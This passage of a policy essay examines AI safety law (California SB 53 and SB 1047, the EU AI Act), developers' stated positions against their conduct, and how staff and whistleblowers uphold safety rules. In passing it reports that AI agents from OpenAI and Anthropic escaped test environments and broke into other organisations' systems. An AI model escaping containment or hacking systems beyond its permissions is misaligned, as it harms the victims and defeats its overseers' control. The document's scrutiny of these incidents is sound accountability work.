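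States can sometimes seek money straight away. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation and that its claims include fraudulent misrepresentation. The Florida Attorney General relies on the state's deceptive-practices law and, like California, on public nuisance. The suit concerns a consumer product more than internal testing, so these laws fit it better than they would fit a case about a safety framework.

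Liability for misleading statements gives developers a reason to say less about their testing, because a developer that publishes nothing can't easily mislead anyone. The companies that say the most face the most legal risk. Privacy lawyers learned this early, and many privacy policies became long, vague and full of reserved rights. SB 53 partly corrects the problem by requiring developers to publish a framework and a report on each model, though these can still be vague.

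### The European inquiry

The European Commission may be the first authority to test one of the new AI laws against a developer. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission had reportedly already asked them by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web.

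Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. But the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. It would be odd to impose that duty and then exempt the development stage. Still, the exemption is in the text, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover will rely on it.

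If the exemption covers internal tests, Europe's strongest powers begin only when a model goes on sale, and most of the 2026 accidents happened before that stage. California's law has a similar gap. Developers must describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but they send the details to the state in confidence.

### What eleven months of law can show

Developers now publish more than they did before SB 53 passed. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a legal framework that didn't exist before then, and OpenAI can no longer lawfully publish reports on its major models weeks after releasing the models. Outsiders have also used the new documents. The Midas Project could find the missing tiers because OpenAI had to publish both the promise and the reports, and OpenAI had to explain itself publicly.

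The new law played a smaller part in the year's most important disclosures. Hugging Face already knew about the attack on its systems, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, starting in April. Brinsa notes that the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic deserves credit for the search, though a competitor's disclosure apparently prompted it. Bonta's lawsuit made public the figure of more than 80 losses of control, after an investigation in which he could demand answers.

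Changes in conduct caused by the law are much harder to find. SB 53 had been in force for over six months when OpenAI's models escaped, and OpenAI's most expensive precautions came after that accident. The law may have made it riskier to ignore the evidence that Astra was Critical, but so did the publicity. Every large American developer came under SB 53 on the same day, so there is no similar company outside the law to compare them with. If a company's lawyers stopped a release because it would have breached the framework, the company would probably never announce it.

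There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53 so far, which is unsurprising for a law less than a year old. Developers have therefore learned little about how strictly the state will apply it. Shimshack and Ward found that paper mills responded strongly to a single fine on a neighbouring mill. AI developers have instead seen the state sue one of them under other laws. That lawsuit may make them more careful with their test environments and public statements without making them read their frameworks more closely.

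California's first official reports are due in January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must summarise the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must summarise reports from whistleblowers. Both must combine the information and remove names. Because there are so few developers, hiding their identities may mean leaving out most of what an outsider would want to know. A report of no incidents could mean only that nothing met the narrow definition. The companies' assessments of their internal models will stay confidential. The lawsuit could reveal more, since a judge can order OpenAI to hand over records that Bonta says it has withheld.

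## Whether developers keep the rules they say they accept

If accepting a rule makes a company keep it, the developers that welcomed safety laws should behave better than those that fought them. Developers have taken positions on two California bills and on the EU's Code of Practice. The legislature passed the first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. The second, SB 53, became law a year later.

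### What the companies objected to

A company may oppose a rule as illegitimate because it thinks the rule-maker had no right to make it or used an unfair process. It may also oppose a rule because it finds it unworkable or too expensive, while fully accepting the legislature's right to pass it.

In a letter to state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) objected mainly that the federal government should regulate risks such as biological and nuclear weapons, because they are matters of national security. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, but a company that thinks the federal government should make the rules has little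 reason to argue about the details of a state bill.

Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that in theory the federal government might handle such risks best, but that Congress probably wouldn't act in time. It mostly objected that parts of the bill were unworkable. It disliked the state's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections it called "overly expansive". Even so, it thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

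The same letter contains a good argument against relying on acceptance. Anthropic wrote that if the law required only transparency, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 is fairly close to such a law, since it punishes a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one.

Meta, too, complained in June 2024 that the bill was unworkable. In a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, it criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing unrealistic obligations on companies that release their models openly. ThePrint reports that Google also raised concerns, and that Meta thought the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that California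 should probably pass it.

The companies split differently over the EU's Code. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. Google signed while warning that it could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, gave two main reasons in July 2025. He said the Code created legal uncertainty, a complaint about workability. He also said it went far beyond the AI Act, and so disputed the drafters' authority to impose duties that Europe's legislators had not. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the copyright rules overreach and said other parts would harm innovation.

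Hardly anyone complained of an unfair process. OpenAI thanked Wiener for his staff's engagement over several months, and legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments. Hundreds of organisations helped draft the Code, and model developers had their own workshops. Tyler's theory of procedural justice predicts that people accept a decision more readily when they have been heard. Anthropic did become more favourable to SB 1047, but OpenAI still opposed it and Meta still refused to sign the Code. Because the amendments gave Anthropic much of what it asked for, we can't tell whether it was responding to fair treatment or to a bill it liked better.

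### How OpenAI's position changed

When California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked Governor Newsom in a letter to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a voluntary agreement with a federal agency, so in effect it was asking the state to accept a promise it could withdraw as compliance with the law. In its post introducing the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety.

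A year later, OpenAI asked California for more regulation, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It proposed that SB 53 require companies to monitor models during training and testing, and to have stronger cybersecurity. OpenAI still wanted national rules, and Willing (2026), in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*, reports that it wanted "compatible" state laws that could become the basis for them.

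California had no more authority over national security in 2026 than in 2024. Perhaps authority had never been OpenAI's main concern. Or the accident may have persuaded it that waiting for Congress was too dangerous, as Anthropic had argued two years earlier. Either way, OpenAI's opinion of the state's right to regulate was not fixed enough for anyone to predict its conduct from it.

### Positions and conduct compared

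| Developer | Position on the rules | Main objections | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautiously favoured SB 1047, endorsed SB 53, signed the Code | Workability | Built costly safeguards against biological weapons; dropped its commitment to pause; later delayed a training run |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, sought another way to comply with SB 53, signed the Code, then asked for a stronger SB 53 | Authority and cost | Released GPT-4.1 without a safety report; left required risk tiers out of its 2026 reports; paused training and shelved a model |
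| Google | Raised concerns about SB 1047, signed the Code with reservations | Cost | Published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card about three weeks late; weakened its pause pledge |
| Meta | Criticised SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step after it passed, refused the Code | Workability; authority in the case of the Code | Published a safety framework on time, then weakened its pause pledge |
| xAI | Musk backed SB 1047; signed only the Code's safety chapter | Cost and overreach, outside the safety chapter | Missed its own deadline for a framework; published Grok 4's model card about six weeks late |

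xAI is the most awkward case for the durability claim. Musk supported the stricter California bill when OpenAI, Google and Meta all had objections, and xAI accepted the part of the Code that concerns safety. Yet Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to decisions about release. Meta objected more than any of the others, but it rose from sixth to fourth place in the index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

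The institute's reviewers found a similar gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring messages diverged from the companies' commercial behaviour and positions on legislation. They concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so it doesn't cover OpenAI's pause or its request for a stronger SB 53. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for retreating from its commitment to pause, but didn't include it with the other three companies.

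Five companies are too few to test the claim properly, and the result depends almost entirely on how we classify one of them, xAI. The index ranks them in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Suppose we rank them by how far they accepted the rules and get Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The correlation between the two orders is 0.4, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two random orders of five companies would match at least that well about a quarter of the time. But if we dismiss Musk's support as just talk and move xAI to the bottom of the acceptance ranking, the orders match perfectly.

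The index is also an imperfect measure of conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the grades are based largely on public documents, and also on a survey that five of the nine companies completed. xAI did not respond. A developer that accepts safety rules is probably also more willing to answer a safety group's questions, which would make acceptance look more closely related to conduct than it is.

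### Rules that companies already kept

Even a strong correlation between accepting a rule and keeping it wouldn't show that acceptance came first. A company may call a rule legitimate because it already keeps it. Anthropic noted in 2024 that the safety protocols in SB 1047 resembled frameworks that it, Google and OpenAI had already adopted, and judged the burden feasible "for companies like ours". OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 would likewise have treated things the company had already agreed to do as compliance.

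Companies also became friendlier to California's rules as those rules became less demanding. SB 1047 required yearly outside audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and safety measures before training began. SB 53 left out all three, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 1047 would also have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, those limits would be $50 million and $150 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Meta called the first bill unrealistic and the second a positive step, but this shift may reflect a change in the law more than a change in Meta.

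A company's attitude and conduct can also have a common cause. Anthropic's founders worried about catastrophic risk, which could explain both its safeguards and its support for legislation. OpenAI restricted its research and asked for a stronger law after the accident, so its greater acceptance of regulation can't have caused the precautions it had already taken.

A better test would track a rule that a developer accepted before it became hard to keep. The closest case is Anthropic's commitment to pause, which the company accepted but later abandoned.

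### How staff can uphold a rule

A corporate letter mostly expresses the views of the executives who approved it, and the employees who carry out a rule may see it differently. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of California AI* reports that staff at the three companies publicly backed SB 1047 while their employers objected to it. Over a thousand frontier-company employees later signed *Pacing the Frontier*. These petitions show that many employees care about the problem, but not what share of them would delay a launch over it, because signers are self-selected. Measuring that share would require a survey that also reached employees who didn't sign.

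Committed staff can uphold a rule that no regulator enforces. They run the tests and write the reports, so they can refuse to approve a result they don't believe. They can also take the problem to the board or threaten to leave for a rival.

A few people may account for most of this protection. Suppose ten employees review a model. Two of them each have a 40% chance of objecting to a dangerous shortcut, and the other eight each have a 5% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one objects is 76%. Replacing the first two with people like the other eight lowers it to 40%, even though the company's written rule and the number of reviewers stay the same.

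A safety reviewer's objection only has an effect if someone acts on it. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Even if every safety reviewer at these companies accepts a rule, whether it is kept may depend on executives who are less committed to it.

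Employees do not always use their power to push for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within days. The staff had been strong enough to overrule the board, whose formal duty was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares.

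### When committed staff leave or are overruled

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to work on controlling AI much smarter than people. The promise was unusually easy to measure. *Fortune* reported the following May that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had not kept the promise. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which left no one to claim the rest of the computing power.

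OpenAI reportedly ignored staff warnings before the Hugging Face incident, which fits the same pattern. If the account that Duball summarises is accurate, the company had people who took security seriously, but they lacked the authority to slow the work down.

David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next with less care than he thought necessary. He particularly disliked its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared, and wanted precautions closer to those in nuclear power and aviation. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarizes his complaint as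 one about culture, not a missing rule.

OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done both in recent months, which gives the reply some support. But the training pause followed an accident, and Robinson had objected to waiting for problems to show where safeguards are needed. A framework can require a safety report before every launch without allowing enough time to write it well. Robinson's departure also leaves OpenAI with one fewer person who, like the trade officials Chayes and Chayes described, would be embarrassed by a breach of rules he helped to write.

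Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers who see the danger keep working because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

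Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, largely agreed with him in public. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This was his personal view, but senior employees rarely say such things about their employer's work, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of open disagreement. The two men's shared belief in the danger also did little to determine what they did, since one left because of it and Hubinger stayed.

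Coxon told *Time* that many colleagues felt "almost resignation". They had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own part of it safe. People who feel this way may follow every safety procedure and still not resist when management changes one, because they no longer expect resistance to affect the outcome.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), that staff who prioritize safety should leave because their work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough. He said this was partly because safety work sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders, and said he wasn't judging those who stay. Bengio also has an interest in people leaving, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit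 that builds AI it hopes will be safe by design, and he invited readers to join such efforts.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the risk in this advice. The people who care most about a decline in quality are often the first to leave, and then they are no longer there to make the complaints that might have reversed it. A company that loses its most worried employees can replace them with less worried ones.

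How much this matters depends on who leaves. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, and if enough people like him left, development might slow regardless of what their replacements believed. Robinson scrutinised launches, and when a safety reviewer leaves, the protection they provided may disappear. Bengio's advice is therefore stronger for researchers who build capabilities than for the few people who could stop a bad launch, unless those people are already being ignored.

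### Speaking up and whistleblower protection

Staff who stay also need to be able to speak up without losing their jobs. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information and denied that the decision was about safety concerns or speaking out. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

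Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

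OpenAI hasn't given enough detail for outsiders to judge whether the dismissals were justified. Companies do have secrets that staff must keep, including security secrets. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened, and the three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Their work also concerned the exchange of information that contingent compliance depends on. If employees now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions or talk to their counterparts at a rival, each company will find it harder to learn whether the others are keeping their promises.

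SB 53 gives this kind of communication little protection. It forbids retaliation against covered safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to deal with the problem. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, competitors, or journalists. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers must also tell employees their rights and maintain anonymous reporting channels. But in a small safety team, managers may easily guess who wrote an anonymous report.

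The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblower protection in their long letters on SB 1047. Anthropic, the developer most favourable to the bill, did object to that protection. The Future of Life Institute rates Meta's current whistleblowing policy as reasonable on paper, but says Meta undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report a broken safety rule will probably pay more attention to how the company treated its last critic than to the policy's wording.
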